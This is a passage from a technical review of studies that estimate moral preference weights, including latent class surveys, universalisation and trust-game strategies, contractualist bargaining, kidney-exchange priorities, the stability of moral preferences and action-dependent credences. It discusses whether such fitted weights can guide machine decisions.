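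Ratios within a class avoid the problem. The published coefficients imply that the want-it-all class would accept about €87 more tax per car owner per year to prevent one death a year, compared with €21 for the efficient class and €13 for the financially driven class. These figures describe the classes' priorities well, but a weighted sum also requires a way to compare how strongly the classes feel.

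### Tax bills and moral theories

The financially driven class contributes 0.684 to the total in favour of policy 3, but it is unclear whether this class holds a moral theory. The survey described the tax as applying to each car owner "including yourself". One member of the class might believe that vehicle taxes are unjust while another might just want to pay less, and the model would assign both the same coefficient.

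The review *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics* (Smeele, Chorus and colleagues, 2023) describes the economist John Harsanyi's distinction between personal and moral preferences. Personal preferences reflect a person's own interests and those of people close to them, while moral preferences are about what is right. Only moral preferences look like candidates for choiceworthiness, and the commuters' answers mix the two. The safety coefficients have the same problem, since respondents could picture themselves among the injured. Chorus and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect it had little effect because the individual risk was so small.

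Removing the financially driven class would leave policy 3 barely ahead, with 0.860 against 0.808. But the remaining votes for policy 3 come from people who care most about travel time, and the survey's description of travel time also included their own. An analyst who tried to remove self-interest from the weights would have to decide which classes were selfish, and the survey didn't collect people's reasons.

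The article's claim that the financially driven class cares only about tax may also be wrong. The class's coefficient for deaths is −0.561, larger in magnitude than the efficient class's −0.36, and both have a p-value of 0.06. The class has too few people to tell whether they are indifferent to deaths or moderately concerned about them.

Martinho and colleagues are more cautious about named theories. They call a vector of coefficients a multidimensional moral theory, but decline to link any class to consequentialism or deontology. They acknowledge that adding up consequences suits a consequentialist view. All three classes add up consequences and differ only in which ones they emphasise, so the shares of 0.14, 0.65 and 0.22 do not measure how many commuters are deontologists.

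Chorus and colleagues designed the survey to detect something closer to a deontological principle, an objection to trading "sacred" things, such as lives, for "secular" ones, such as money. They added a fixed penalty for any policy that increased injuries or deaths while lowering tax or travel time. The penalty was −0.44, not much smaller than the effect of an extra 20 minutes of travel, though it narrowly missed significance in a two-sided test. It was clearer in models that let coefficients differ between people. Policy 3 would incur this penalty and policy 16 would not, but the three-class model has no such term. Martinho and colleagues suggest adding one in future work. *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, the first author's doctoral dissertation (Martins Martinho Bessa, 2022), calls the study an empirical illustration of moral uncertainty, which is a fair description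 given its sample of 99 commuters.

### Latent classes in health policy

Later work combines the penalty with latent classes and asks people about their moral beliefs as well. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, surveyed the Dutch public about two health policies. In the first survey, 708 people each made 14 choices between insurance policies that differed in monthly premiums and in the number of patients who would die because of inadequate coverage. The researchers found three classes:

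| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share | 0.172 | 0.313 | 0.515 |
| Coefficient per 1,000 deaths | −0.064 | −0.157 | −0.023 |
| Coefficient per €1 of monthly premium | −0.381 | −0.053 | −0.053 |
| Monthly premium accepted to save 1,000 lives | €0.17 | €2.98 | €0.43 |

Class 1 would pay less than half as much as class 3 to save patients' lives, even though its coefficients for deaths are almost three times as large. Its coefficients are large mainly because its members react strongly to price or answer more consistently.

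Smeele and colleagues don't propose using the shares as credences. If somebody did, class 1 would supply about 60% of the average coefficient for premiums, though it contains 17% of the people. If we ignore the penalties, a machine using the averaged coefficients would accept an extra €0.66 a month to save 1,000 lives. Averaging the three amounts people would pay instead gives €1.18.

All three classes had a penalty for policies that lowered premiums below their current level but increased deaths. It was largest relative to the price of insurance in class 2, whose members would pay about €38 a month to avoid such a trade, compared with €7 in class 1. Classes 2 and 3 also had a second penalty, for policies that increased deaths and raised premiums, but by less than the alternative. The researchers set a penalty to zero wherever its estimate was significantly positive, because their theory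 doesn't allow for people who like such trades. This appears to have happened to the second penalty in class 1, so the classes partly reflect the theory that the study was testing.

The questions about moral beliefs provide a partial check on what the classes represent. Members of class 2 were more likely than members of class 3 to say that society must care for vulnerable people and that decisions should consider patients' suffering, and they were less likely to be religious. The researchers describe class 1 as more economically rational or utilitarian, partly because its members felt less obligation to their community. But class 1 was also more likely than class 3 to say that patients' suffering should count, and this association was stronger than in class 2. The label "utilitarian" is doubtful because members of class 1 would pay only €0.17 a month to save a thousand lives.

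The second survey asked 691 people about paying to make lower-quality donor organs suitable for transplant, and produced four classes. In the smallest class (share 0.156), only the number of deaths, not premiums or patients' quality of life, clearly affected people's choices. This was also the only class with a penalty for trading lives or health for money, though the penalty was significant only at the 10% level. Smeele and colleagues suggest that its members, who tended to be older than those in some of the other classes, may have stronger deontological or sacred-value commitments. But a consequentialist who counted only lives saved would give much the same answers.

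## Models that assign people or judgments to different moral strategies

People in different latent classes in these surveys differ mainly in how much weight they give the same few considerations. Other researchers start with whole procedures for reaching a moral judgment and estimate how many people use each one. A procedure can at least resemble a moral theory, but the estimated shares depend heavily on which procedures the researchers include.

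### What if everyone felt free to do that?

Many people feel obliged to vote, although a single vote almost never changes a national election. If pressed, they may ask what would happen if nobody voted. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) call this reasoning universalisation in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*. A person who universalises judges an action by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. By this test it is fine to become a dentist, because few people want to, even though society would collapse if everyone became one.

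In their main dilemma, twenty holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let them catch many more fish. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but if more than seven do, the fish die out by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In the low-interest version, the other 19 don't want to use it. In the high-interest version, they would all like to, but each has decided against it out of concern for the fish. John's use of the hook is harmless in both versions, and no rule forbids it.

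Let U(n) be the total utility when n people use the hook, nₐ the number who actually use it now, and nᵢ the number who would use it if they felt free to. The outcome-based model compares the world as it is with the world after one more person acts:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ × (U(nₐ) − U(nₐ + 1)) + β))

The universalising model compares a world in which nobody feels free to act with one in which everybody does:

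P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ × (U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

Both are versions of the logit rule. The parameter τ sets how strongly utility affects the judgment, and β sets which judgment people favor when the two worlds are equally good. The rule-based model doesn't use utility. Its probability that a person finds the action acceptable is p if no rule forbids the action and 1 − p if one does.

Suppose U is 0 if the fish survive and −1 if they die out, with τ = 4 and β = −2. The universalising model then gives John's action an 88% chance of being judged acceptable in the low-interest version and 12% in the high-interest version. The outcome-based model gives 88% in both versions, and the rule-based model's figure is also the same in both.

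In the experiment, 76% of participants found the action acceptable in the low-interest version and 44% in the high-interest version. Participants might have inferred from the 19 abstainers that the community disapproved of the hook, so Levine and colleagues ran a second experiment in which everyone else always abstained because they were committed to traditional fishing. In that experiment, 93% found John's action acceptable when any number of hooks would have been harmless, compared with 51% when more than five would have destroyed the fish.

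To see how individuals judge, they then gave 350 people six versions each, with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 or 19 others interested. Their main analysis sorted people by their answers instead of fitting a mixture of the three formulas. John's action was acceptable to 55% of people in every version and to 18% in none. The other 27% changed their answers between versions, mostly at the point where the fish would start to die if everyone interested did what John did.

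Levine and colleagues fitted the universalising formula only to this last group. It fitted better when they used utilities estimated by a separate group of participants (AIC 609) than when they assumed that utility drops exactly at the stated threshold (AIC 621). This is good evidence that the 27% responded to the harm they imagined, but the comparison doesn't measure how well the three strategies together explain the whole sample.

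A full mixture would work like the latent class model, with strategies in place of classes. It could also allow for careless answers, which sorting people by their pattern of answers cannot. If people answered carelessly 5% of the time, about 26% of those with a uniform view would give at least one inconsistent answer and be placed in the group that varied. But random errors wouldn't cluster at the threshold, and they would have narrowed the 32-point gap in the first experiment, so a share of roughly a quarter to a third is plausible. That share describes a selected group, since half of the 700 people recruited for the six-version study failed the control questions.

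The other two shares are harder to interpret. Someone who always finds the hook acceptable may be looking at outcomes, or may see no rule against it. Someone who never finds it acceptable may believe in a rule against it, but 14.6% of the participants who rated utilities thought that even one hook would make things worse, so someone judging by outcomes could also say no every time. The study identifies universalisers well but has trouble separating the two strategies that most resemble utilitarianism and deontology.

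### Adding a third strategy to the list

The fishing data can illustrate what happens to the weights when a model omits a strategy. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 55% judge by outcomes, the 18% follow a rule against the hook, and the 27% universalise without error. A researcher who has never thought of universalisation fits a model with only the first two strategies.

Half the participants read about a lake that could sustain four hooks but would be emptied by seven. Universalisers accept John's hook in two of the six versions of this story. The other half read about a lake that could sustain ten hooks but would be emptied by thirteen, and universalisers accept his hook in four of those six versions. If the two-strategy model assigns a strategy to each judgment separately, it counts every acceptance as judging by outcomes and every refusal as rule-following. If it assigns each person one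 strategy and allows for slips, it classes nearly all universalisers as rule-followers with the first lake and as judging by outcomes with the second.

| Model | Outcomes | Rule | Universalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strategies, either lake | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Two strategies per judgment, fragile lake | 0.64 | 0.36 | – |
| Two strategies per judgment, robust lake | 0.73 | 0.27 | – |
| Two strategies per person, fragile lake | 0.55 | 0.45 | – |
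| Two strategies per person, robust lake | 0.82 | 0.18 | – |

Adding the third strategy doesn't reduce the weights of the first two proportionally. In the per-judgment model, the weight on outcomes falls by 0.09 and the weight on the rule by 0.18 at the fragile lake, and these amounts are swapped at the robust lake. In the per-person model, the whole 0.27 comes from one strategy, and which one depends on the lake. A philosopher who learns of a third moral theory also has to reduce their credence in the other two, but the size of each reduction shouldn't depend on how many hooks a lake can support.

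Even when a model includes all three strategies, someone still has to decide which moral theory the 27% supports, because universalisation has a place in several. It appears in Kant's ethics, in rule utilitarianism, which favours the rules with the best consequences, and in contractualism, which judges actions by what the people affected could agree to. Levine and colleagues tested one Kantian reading, on which an action is wrong if everyone's doing it would defeat its purpose. In their test, John ran a tour boat and could profit from a new motor oil whether or not the fish survived. Participants still found his action less acceptable when the fishermen also wanted the oil (42% against 71%), so they were considering everyone's welfare and not only John's aims.

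The experiments can't separate the two remaining theories, rule utilitarianism and contractualism. In the example, utilitarianism's total share rises to 0.82 if universalisers are rule utilitarians and stays at 0.55 if they are contractualists. The review *Contractualist Moral Cognition* suggests they are contractualists, since it lists universalisation as a form of contractualist reasoning.

### Moral opportunists in a trust game

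In *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019) found that many people didn't keep to one strategy in a game about repaying trust. In an ordinary trust game, an investor sends some tokens to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies them by four, and the trustee decides how many to give back. Trustees commonly return about half. They may do this because they dislike unequal outcomes (inequity aversion) or because they want to avoid disappointing the investor (guilt aversion), and both motives lead them to return the same amount.

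Van Baar and colleagues separated them by changing the multiplier in secret. The investor always believes that it is four, but in a quarter of rounds it is two and in another quarter it is six. Only the trustee knows. If the investor sends all ten tokens, the strategies predict roughly these repayments:

| Strategy | ×2 (20 tokens) | ×4 (40 tokens) | ×6 (60 tokens) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
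| Inequity aversion | 10 | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Guilt aversion | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Moral opportunism | 10 | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| Greed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

A moral opportunist splits the money equally when there is less than the investor thinks, and returns the amount the investor expects when there is more. Each repayment satisfies a recognisable principle, and the opportunist always makes the smaller one.

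A single utility function covers all four strategies:

U = Θ × π − (1 − Θ) × min(guilt + Φ, inequity − Φ)

Here π is the fraction of the tokens that the trustee keeps. Guilt grows with the square of the gap between the repayment and what the investor expects, and inequity grows with the square of the departure from an equal split. A trustee with a Θ of 1 cares only about money. Because the formula counts only the smaller of the two penalties, a trustee with a low Θ and a Φ of 0 can satisfy either principle and ignore the other, which produces opportunism. A negative Φ pushes the trustee towards guilt aversion in every round, and a positive Φ towards inequity aversion.

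Van Baar and colleagues estimated Θ and Φ for each of 57 participants, who played as trustees in a brain scanner. They also simulated the behaviour that many other combinations of Θ and Φ would produce, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the combinations into four zones of similar behaviour. They then assigned each participant a strategy according to the zone their estimates fell in. They classified 42% of participants as inequity-averse, 9% as guilt-averse, 37% as opportunist and 12% as greedy. A repeat of the experiment with 102 people gave a similar distribution, and *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population* reports about 40% inequity-averse, 10% guilt-averse and 40% opportunist.

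The model predicted participants' choices well, explaining 86% of the variance on average in rounds left out of the fitting. Its AIC was 229 lower than that of a model with greed alone and 82 lower than with guilt aversion alone, but only 11 lower than with inequity aversion alone. Many participants were close to the boundary between two zones. The boundaries came from simulations rather than the participants' data, which guards against drawing them to suit the sample, but another reasonable clustering method might have put several people in a different group.

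The opportunists are a more serious problem for anyone who wants one fixed weight per principle. If everybody behaved exactly as the table predicts, 79% of participants would split the money equally at ×2, and 9% would pay what the investor expected. At ×6, 42% of the same participants would split it equally, and 46% would pay what the investor expected. Equal division would therefore get a weight of about 0.61 averaged over equal numbers of ×2 and ×6 rounds, but 0.51 with three ×6 rounds for every ×2 round, even though no participant's strategy had changed.

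Brain activity gives some support to the idea that opportunists really switch principles. In 19 of the 21 opportunists, activity looked more like that of inequity-averse participants at ×2 and more like that of guilt-averse participants at ×6. But the guilt-averse pattern came from only five people.

A modeller could avoid the averaging by giving opportunism its own weight of 0.37. But van Baar and colleagues suggest that opportunists want to earn as much as they can while still being able to justify what they do. This is a plausible account of human motivation, but it would be a strange theory for a machine to have credence in, because the machine would look through the available moral theories for one that permitted whatever benefited its owner most.

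### Imagined bargains

In opportunism, people use whichever principle serves their self-interest in the situation. Later work on contractualism proposes a more defensible reason for switching principles. People may use virtual bargaining, in which they imagine what those affected by an action would agree to if they could negotiate, and break a rule if those people would agree to it. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested this with stories in which a rich stranger offers a man called Hank money to damage his neighbour's property, for example by painting the house blue. Property rights forbid this, but the neighbour might well agree to it for a share of $1 million.

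Under the strict rule-based model, Hank should always refuse. Under a model that maximises total welfare, he may accept whenever the money exceeds the damage, and he has no special reason to share it with the neighbour. Under the bargaining model, he may accept if the offer could cover what the neighbour would want, but he must pay the neighbour either compensation or half the money.

In the first study, offers ranged from $100 to $1 million. Acceptability rose with the offer and fell with the compensation people said they would want for the damage. Many participants thought Hank should pay the neighbour exactly half. But 59.7% rejected every case they saw.

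The second study made the strategies easier to tell apart. Hank has to choose a stranger, Steve, from the phone book and paint his house without being able to ask him. Hank has also read about Carol, whose house somebody repainted by mistake. The 163 participants chose the most acceptable course of action:

| Choice | Share |
|---|---|
| Accept and pay Steve | 42.3% |
| Refuse | 41.7% |
| Accept and pay both Steve and Carol | 10.4% |
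| Accept and keep the money | 3.7% |
| Accept and give the money to charity | 1.8% |

If we read these figures as weights on theories, contractualism and rules would each get about 0.42 and utilitarianism less than 0.02. The charity option counts as the utilitarian one because giving $1 million to charity would probably do more good than giving it to a homeowner. The list of options matters as much here as the list of strategies, because without the charity option, a utilitarian would have had to choose an answer that the researchers credited to another theory.

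The 41.7% who refused may not all be rule-followers either, because bargaining can also lead to refusal. Levine and colleagues point out that someone could imagine bargaining with the owner, expect the owner to be outraged, and refuse for that reason. Others may consider the wishes of the people involved but also place a high value on everyone following the rules. In a third pair of studies, with 727 participants, people were clearly more likely to choose accepting and sharing the money when the story described the neighbour as reasonable than when it described him as unreasonable.

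Levine and colleagues suggest separating bargainers from strict rule-followers by telling people who refuse that the owner would be happy with the deal. Only the bargainers should then change their minds. One result from the first study suggests that few people treat the property rule as absolute. When the stranger threatened to kill Hank's son instead of offering money, the vast majority thought it was acceptable for Hank to do the damage.

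### Stakes and effort

People can't imagine a negotiation every time they face a rule, and doing so would defeat the purpose of having rules. *Resource rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024), offers a general account of when they should imagine one. The ideal way to make a decision that affects other people would be to gather everyone and negotiate under fair conditions. That is usually impossible, so people use easier approximations. Following a rule takes little effort but sometimes gives the wrong answer. Calculating consequences or imagining a bargain takes more effort and fits the case better. Universalisation is a shortcut for cases with too many people to imagine bargaining with, though it still takes effort and, as *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) points out, a lot of information about the situation. People choose between these methods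 by weighing the effort against the benefit of a better answer.

On this account, the share of people's judgments that come from rules doesn't indicate their credence in deontology. Someone with full credence in contractualism might still follow rules in 90% of everyday decisions because little is at stake in those decisions.

Wu, Ren and colleagues, in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, tested whether higher stakes lead people away from rules. They assigned 200 participants to one of two stories, each with a low-stakes and a high-stakes version. In the first, a doctor can treat ten patients in order of arrival or start with someone who is more seriously ill than the first in line. The symptoms range from low to medium severity in one version and from medium to high in the other. In the second, a stranger offers Hank either $50,000 or $5 million to paint ten neighbours' front doors blue.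 Participants rated both following and breaking the rule from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable):

| Action | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the first patient in line | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Treat someone else first | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Turn the stranger away | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Paint the doors | 4.4 | 5.3 |

All four differences are statistically significant and go in the predicted direction. In the medical story, the higher stakes reversed the order of the two ratings. In the other story, participants preferred turning the stranger away even at $5 million.

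The ratings don't prove that people changed strategy. Someone who imagined a bargain at both prices should also find the larger offer more acceptable, because the neighbours are more likely to agree to it. In the medical story, Wu and colleagues held constant the gap in severity between the first patient and the sickest one. But the same gap may matter more when the sickest patient could die, so a person who looked only at outcomes might give both sets of answers. The suggested payments to the neighbours are better evidence. They clustered around half of the money, as the bargaining model predicts, when the offer was $5 million but not when it was $50,000.

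Researchers still disagree about how far effort explains the choice of strategy. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), a commentary on the theory, argues that the process people use depends on their preferences among kinds of judgment as well as their computational capacity. In *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have begun to turn the theory into a probabilistic model, which should make such claims easier to test.

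*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) also recommends the framework for AI systems. For each decision, a system built on it would need to estimate how much effort a better method would take and how badly the rule might fail, instead of giving rules a fixed weight such as 0.42.

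## Whether fitted weights hold over time and in new settings

A machine that uses fitted weights will apply them long after the survey, to cases the survey didn't include. That makes sense only if people would give much the same answers on another day and the weights suit the new cases. Most of the evidence on stability comes from kidney allocation, where algorithms already help decide who gets a transplant.

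### Public priorities in a kidney exchange

Many people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, these pairs swap donors. Finding the set of swaps that produces the most transplants is too complex for a person, so exchanges in several countries use algorithms. Committees often decide which patients the algorithms should favour. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried getting those priorities from the public instead.

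They first asked 100 users of Mechanical Turk which attributes of patients an allocation policy morally ought to consider, and which it ought not to. Age received the most answers in favour (80, with 10 against), followed by health-related behaviour (53 and 5) and general health (44 and 9). The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.

The researchers turned each attribute into a choice of two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gives eight kinds of patient. Another 289 people chose between all 28 possible pairs, and the researchers fitted a score p to each kind of patient:

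P(choose i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

This is the logit rule with pᵢ in place of exp(V(i)). Only the ratios between scores matter, so the score of the most popular kind of patient is set to 1.

| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | No | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | In remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | No | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | No | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | In remission | 0.036 |
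| 70 | Rare | In remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | No | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | In remission | 0.003 |

According to these scores, about 81% of people would choose the healthy 30-year-old over the otherwise identical patient in remission. Freedman and colleagues point out that this doesn't make saving the healthy patient four times as important. If an algorithm used the scores that way, one patient of the top kind would outweigh a group of seven patients, one of each other kind, because those seven scores add up to 0.48. Survey participants were never asked to compare different numbers of patients.

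For this reason, the researchers used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then, among the solutions that reach that number, picks the one with the highest total score. In simulations of five years of daily matching, the algorithm matched about 62% of patients whether or not it used the scores. All eight kinds of patient had about the same chance of a match without the scores, but when the algorithm used them, the highest-scoring kind found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring kind. Almost all of the change was among patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type, since the others usually found a donor either way.

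Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and the results barely changed. The sizes of the scores can matter in principle. For example, saving one patient of the top kind and one of the bottom kind scores higher than saving two of the second-best kind under the original scores (1.003 against 0.473), but lower under the evenly spaced numbers (1.993 against 1.998). Such cases evidently had little effect in the simulations. Breaking ties therefore requires much less from fitted weights than maximising expected choiceworthiness does, because it depends almost entirely on their order. Even so, the researchers advise against using these particular weights in a real exchange, which would need finer distinctions and the involvement of patients, donors and surgeons.

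### The same patients on ten different days

All 289 people made each choice only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants chose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 cases per session. Every session included the same six cases, with the patients and their attributes reordered to make the cases harder to recognise. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed only those who gave at least 300 answers (19 and 52 people, respectively).

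Stability here is the share of a person's answers to a case that match that person's most frequent answer, so it can't fall below 50%. The larger study repeated six cases, and stability was at least 99% in the three easy ones and between 86% and 88% in the three hard ones. In one hard case, participants chose between a patient who would gain 25 years of life and had waited five years and a patient who would gain 20 and had waited seven. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time in all six cases. In the smaller study, which described patients by fewer attributes, stability in the harder cases was 90% to 95%.

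In the larger study, 12% to 14% of answers to hard cases went against the participant's own usual choice. A participant's answers to the same case would differ between two sessions more often than that. For example, someone who chooses the same patient 17 times out of 20 has a stability of 85%, but two of her answers picked at random differ 27% of the time.

This doesn't by itself mean that anybody's weights changed. Under the logit rule, even fixed weights produce some inconsistent answers, mostly when two options are close in value. The data fit this pattern well, since participants were less stable when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar totals (the correlation between stability and the size of the gap was 0.43). They also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (a median of 8 seconds against 6), so haste is not the obvious explanation. Some may have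 been indifferent between the patients and picked one arbitrarily.

Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in the weights themselves. They fitted a separate model to each session and measured how often two models predicted the same choice across every possible pair of patients. For comparison, they simulated respondents who follow a fixed rule, such as choosing whoever has waited longest and using the number of dependants only to break ties. The figures below are for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

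| Models compared | Smaller study | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Two sessions of the same person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Two sessions of an invented respondent | 88.3% | 88.6% |

Models fitted to the invented respondents' answers disagree on more than a tenth of cases, even though these respondents never change their rule, because 60 answers are too few to identify the rule exactly. The researchers take the further gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that real people changed how they decided. But the invented respondents never answer at random. Some randomness in a real person's answers would also make the models disagree more, even if the person's weights stayed fixed, so noise alone might explain the gap.

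People seem to agree with themselves across sessions only about six points more often than with strangers, which surprised the researchers. But this comparison probably understates how much people resemble themselves, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of one person's sessions used only 60 answers each.

Boerstler and colleagues think a single survey may be enough when the answers are clear or when 80% to 90% stability is acceptable. But researchers learn the most about a person's weights from hard cases, because many different sets of weights produce the same answers in easy ones.

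### Noise or a change of mind

Suppose Nora chooses patient A in her first five sessions and patient B in her last five, while Omar tosses a coin each time and also chooses each patient five times. Both have a stability of 50%. But Nora may have changed her mind for good, and if she has, a machine acting for her should follow her later answers, whereas Omar's answers contain no preference to follow.

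Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to distinguish such cases in a larger study. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five valid sessions, about two days apart on average. Each session had 60 choices between patients described by eight attributes. Depending on the case, 6% to 20% of answers went against the participant's usual choice. Participants again had more trouble with cases that were close by their own fitted weights. This time, the weights were fitted only to cases that did not repeat.

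The researchers fitted a logit model to each session and measured how far two models agreed beyond chance. If two models agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by luck, the score is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Scores were lower for sessions further apart, as one would expect if people's views were drifting, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then divided participants at the median of each measure:

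| Answers to repeated cases | Models across sessions | People | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important attribute |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but used more attributes at the start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many attributes throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many attributes and kept changing their importance |

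People with stable answers simplified their decisions as the sessions went on, but we can't tell why from their choices alone. A machine should use their later weights if they had worked out what mattered most to them, but their earlier weights if they had become tired of reading eight attributes per patient.

For the 153 people who were unstable on both measures, Keswani and colleagues report that changes in the importance of attributes grew from session to session, with a strong correlation of 0.74. But their measure adds up all the changes so far, so it can only rise, even if people answer at random. This group also answered faster than the 55 people whose models were stable, which may mean they deliberated less.

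Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for these 153 people than for the most stable group. A small language model trained on everyone's pooled answers did worse than the personal networks for all four groups. When the researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, the error rate for the least stable group usually rose over time, but most of the difference between groups was there from the start. For networks trained on the first session, a regression estimates an initial error rate of about 24% for the least stable group and 14% for the most stable, with the gap then widening slowly. This looks more like people who are hard to predict at any time than people whose views moved away from a clear starting point.

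These changes happened over about a week, in laypeople judging imaginary patients, without anything like the chatbot conversations that shifted moral judgments in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. The studies don't show how much the weights would change over the years that a hospital might use them.

### Thresholds, and reasons behind a coefficient

Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why someone's preferences changed, and should also ask people for their reasons. Several of them had already done this on a small scale. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney and asked them to explain three choices between patients.

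Most models of moral preferences assume that each additional unit of an attribute counts the same, but ten of the 20 participants did not reason that way. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Others thought waiting time mattered only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

A threshold like this can make a coefficient useless outside the survey that produced it. Suppose someone ignores waiting time below five years and weighs it heavily after that. Her coefficient for waiting time will be about zero in a survey that compares patients who have waited one year with patients who have waited three, and large in a survey that compares four years with six. Neither coefficient would predict her answers in the other survey, even though she follows the same rule in both.

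Participants also ignored some attributes to make the decision easier. Four changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments. Some said that more information about the patients might change their decision.

The interviews also show that one coefficient can reflect different reasons, as with the commuters' vehicle tax. Some participants wanted to know about a patient's drinking because it might affect how well the patient looked after the new kidney. Others thought that people who had damaged their own health deserved lower priority. The researchers note that concern about future behaviour fits a consequentialist view, while holding past conduct against someone fits it less easily. Either reason could explain the low scores heavy drinkers got from Freedman and colleagues. But the two reasons would lead to different decisions about a patient who drank heavily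 for years and has been sober for ten.

Twenty interviews can't establish how common these ways of reasoning are, and people may not know how they decide. In the larger study, Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions to rate the importance of each attribute. People with stable answers tended to rate more attributes as important than their choices suggested, but two other comparisons of ratings with choices showed no clear difference between people with stable and unstable answers.

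### Credences that depend on the action

Szabo and Modgil argue that weights taken from generic dilemmas need adjusting even if people's answers are stable. In their example, a firefighting robot must choose between saving a patient and saving a store of insulin. It starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology.

To allow for the robot's rushed and unreliable forecast of whether the insulin will be needed, they give each theory a separate credence for each action:

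c(t, a) = α × g(t, a) × C(t)

C(t) is the original credence in theory t. The factor g(t, a), which is above 0 and at most 1, expresses how well the theory can evaluate action a in the circumstances, and α makes the credences for each action sum to 1. Szabo and Modgil set g to 0.1 for utilitarianism's evaluation of saving the insulin and to 1 for everything else. For the insulin, this gives 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for utilitarianism and 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 for the other theory. Dividing each by their sum gives credences of 0.13 and 0.87. For the patient, the credences remain 0.6 and 0.4. A more cautious version uses the smaller of g and C(t) instead of their product, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 for the insulin after the same division.

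In the example, saving the insulin scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, while saving the patient scores 0 under utilitarianism and 3 under deontology. With the cautious rule, the totals are 0.2 for the insulin and 1.2 for the patient, so the robot saves the patient. It would also have saved the patient without the adjustment, since 0.6 × 1 is less than 0.4 × 3. Under the multiplication rule, the adjustment changes the decision only if deontology's score for saving the patient is between about 0.33 and 1.5.

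Szabo and Modgil suggest that the adjustment should also lower credence in rule-based theories when a situation is unexpected. Their example is a park's ban on vehicles, whose writers didn't have ambulances in mind. They don't say how to measure g, and they don't claim that people adjust their credences this way or that machines should.

### Rejecting what every theory prefers

Szabo and Modgil prove that their adjustments, which assign separate credences for each action, can violate the weak Pareto principle. This principle holds that if every theory ranks one action above another, the combined ranking must do so too.

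The example replaces deontology with two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where they exist and otherwise calculates consequences. The other theory is act utilitarianism, which always calculates consequences. The robot's rule about saving lives covers the patient, so two-level utilitarianism can evaluate that action reliably and gets a g of 1. The other three evaluations depend on rushed calculations and get 0.1.

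| | Credence for insulin | Score for insulin | Credence for patient | Score for patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories rate saving the insulin exactly 1 point higher than saving the patient, so any fixed credences would also put it ahead by 1 point. But with separate credences, saving the patient scores higher.

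The general proof uses the same method. It requires one theory to score the worse action higher than another theory scores the better action, like the 3 and 1 here. If nearly all the credence for the worse action goes to the theory that scores it at 3, and nearly all the credence for the better action goes to the theory that scores it at 1, the totals approach 3 and 1, and the worse action wins. Szabo and Modgil show that suitable values of g can produce any set of credences under either of their rules, so neither rule can guarantee that the weak Pareto principle holds.

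They don't see this as a flaw, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their account of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, each department admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university overall admitted women at a lower rate, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The theories correspond to departments, the two actions to men and women, and the credences to the shares of men and women who applied to each department.

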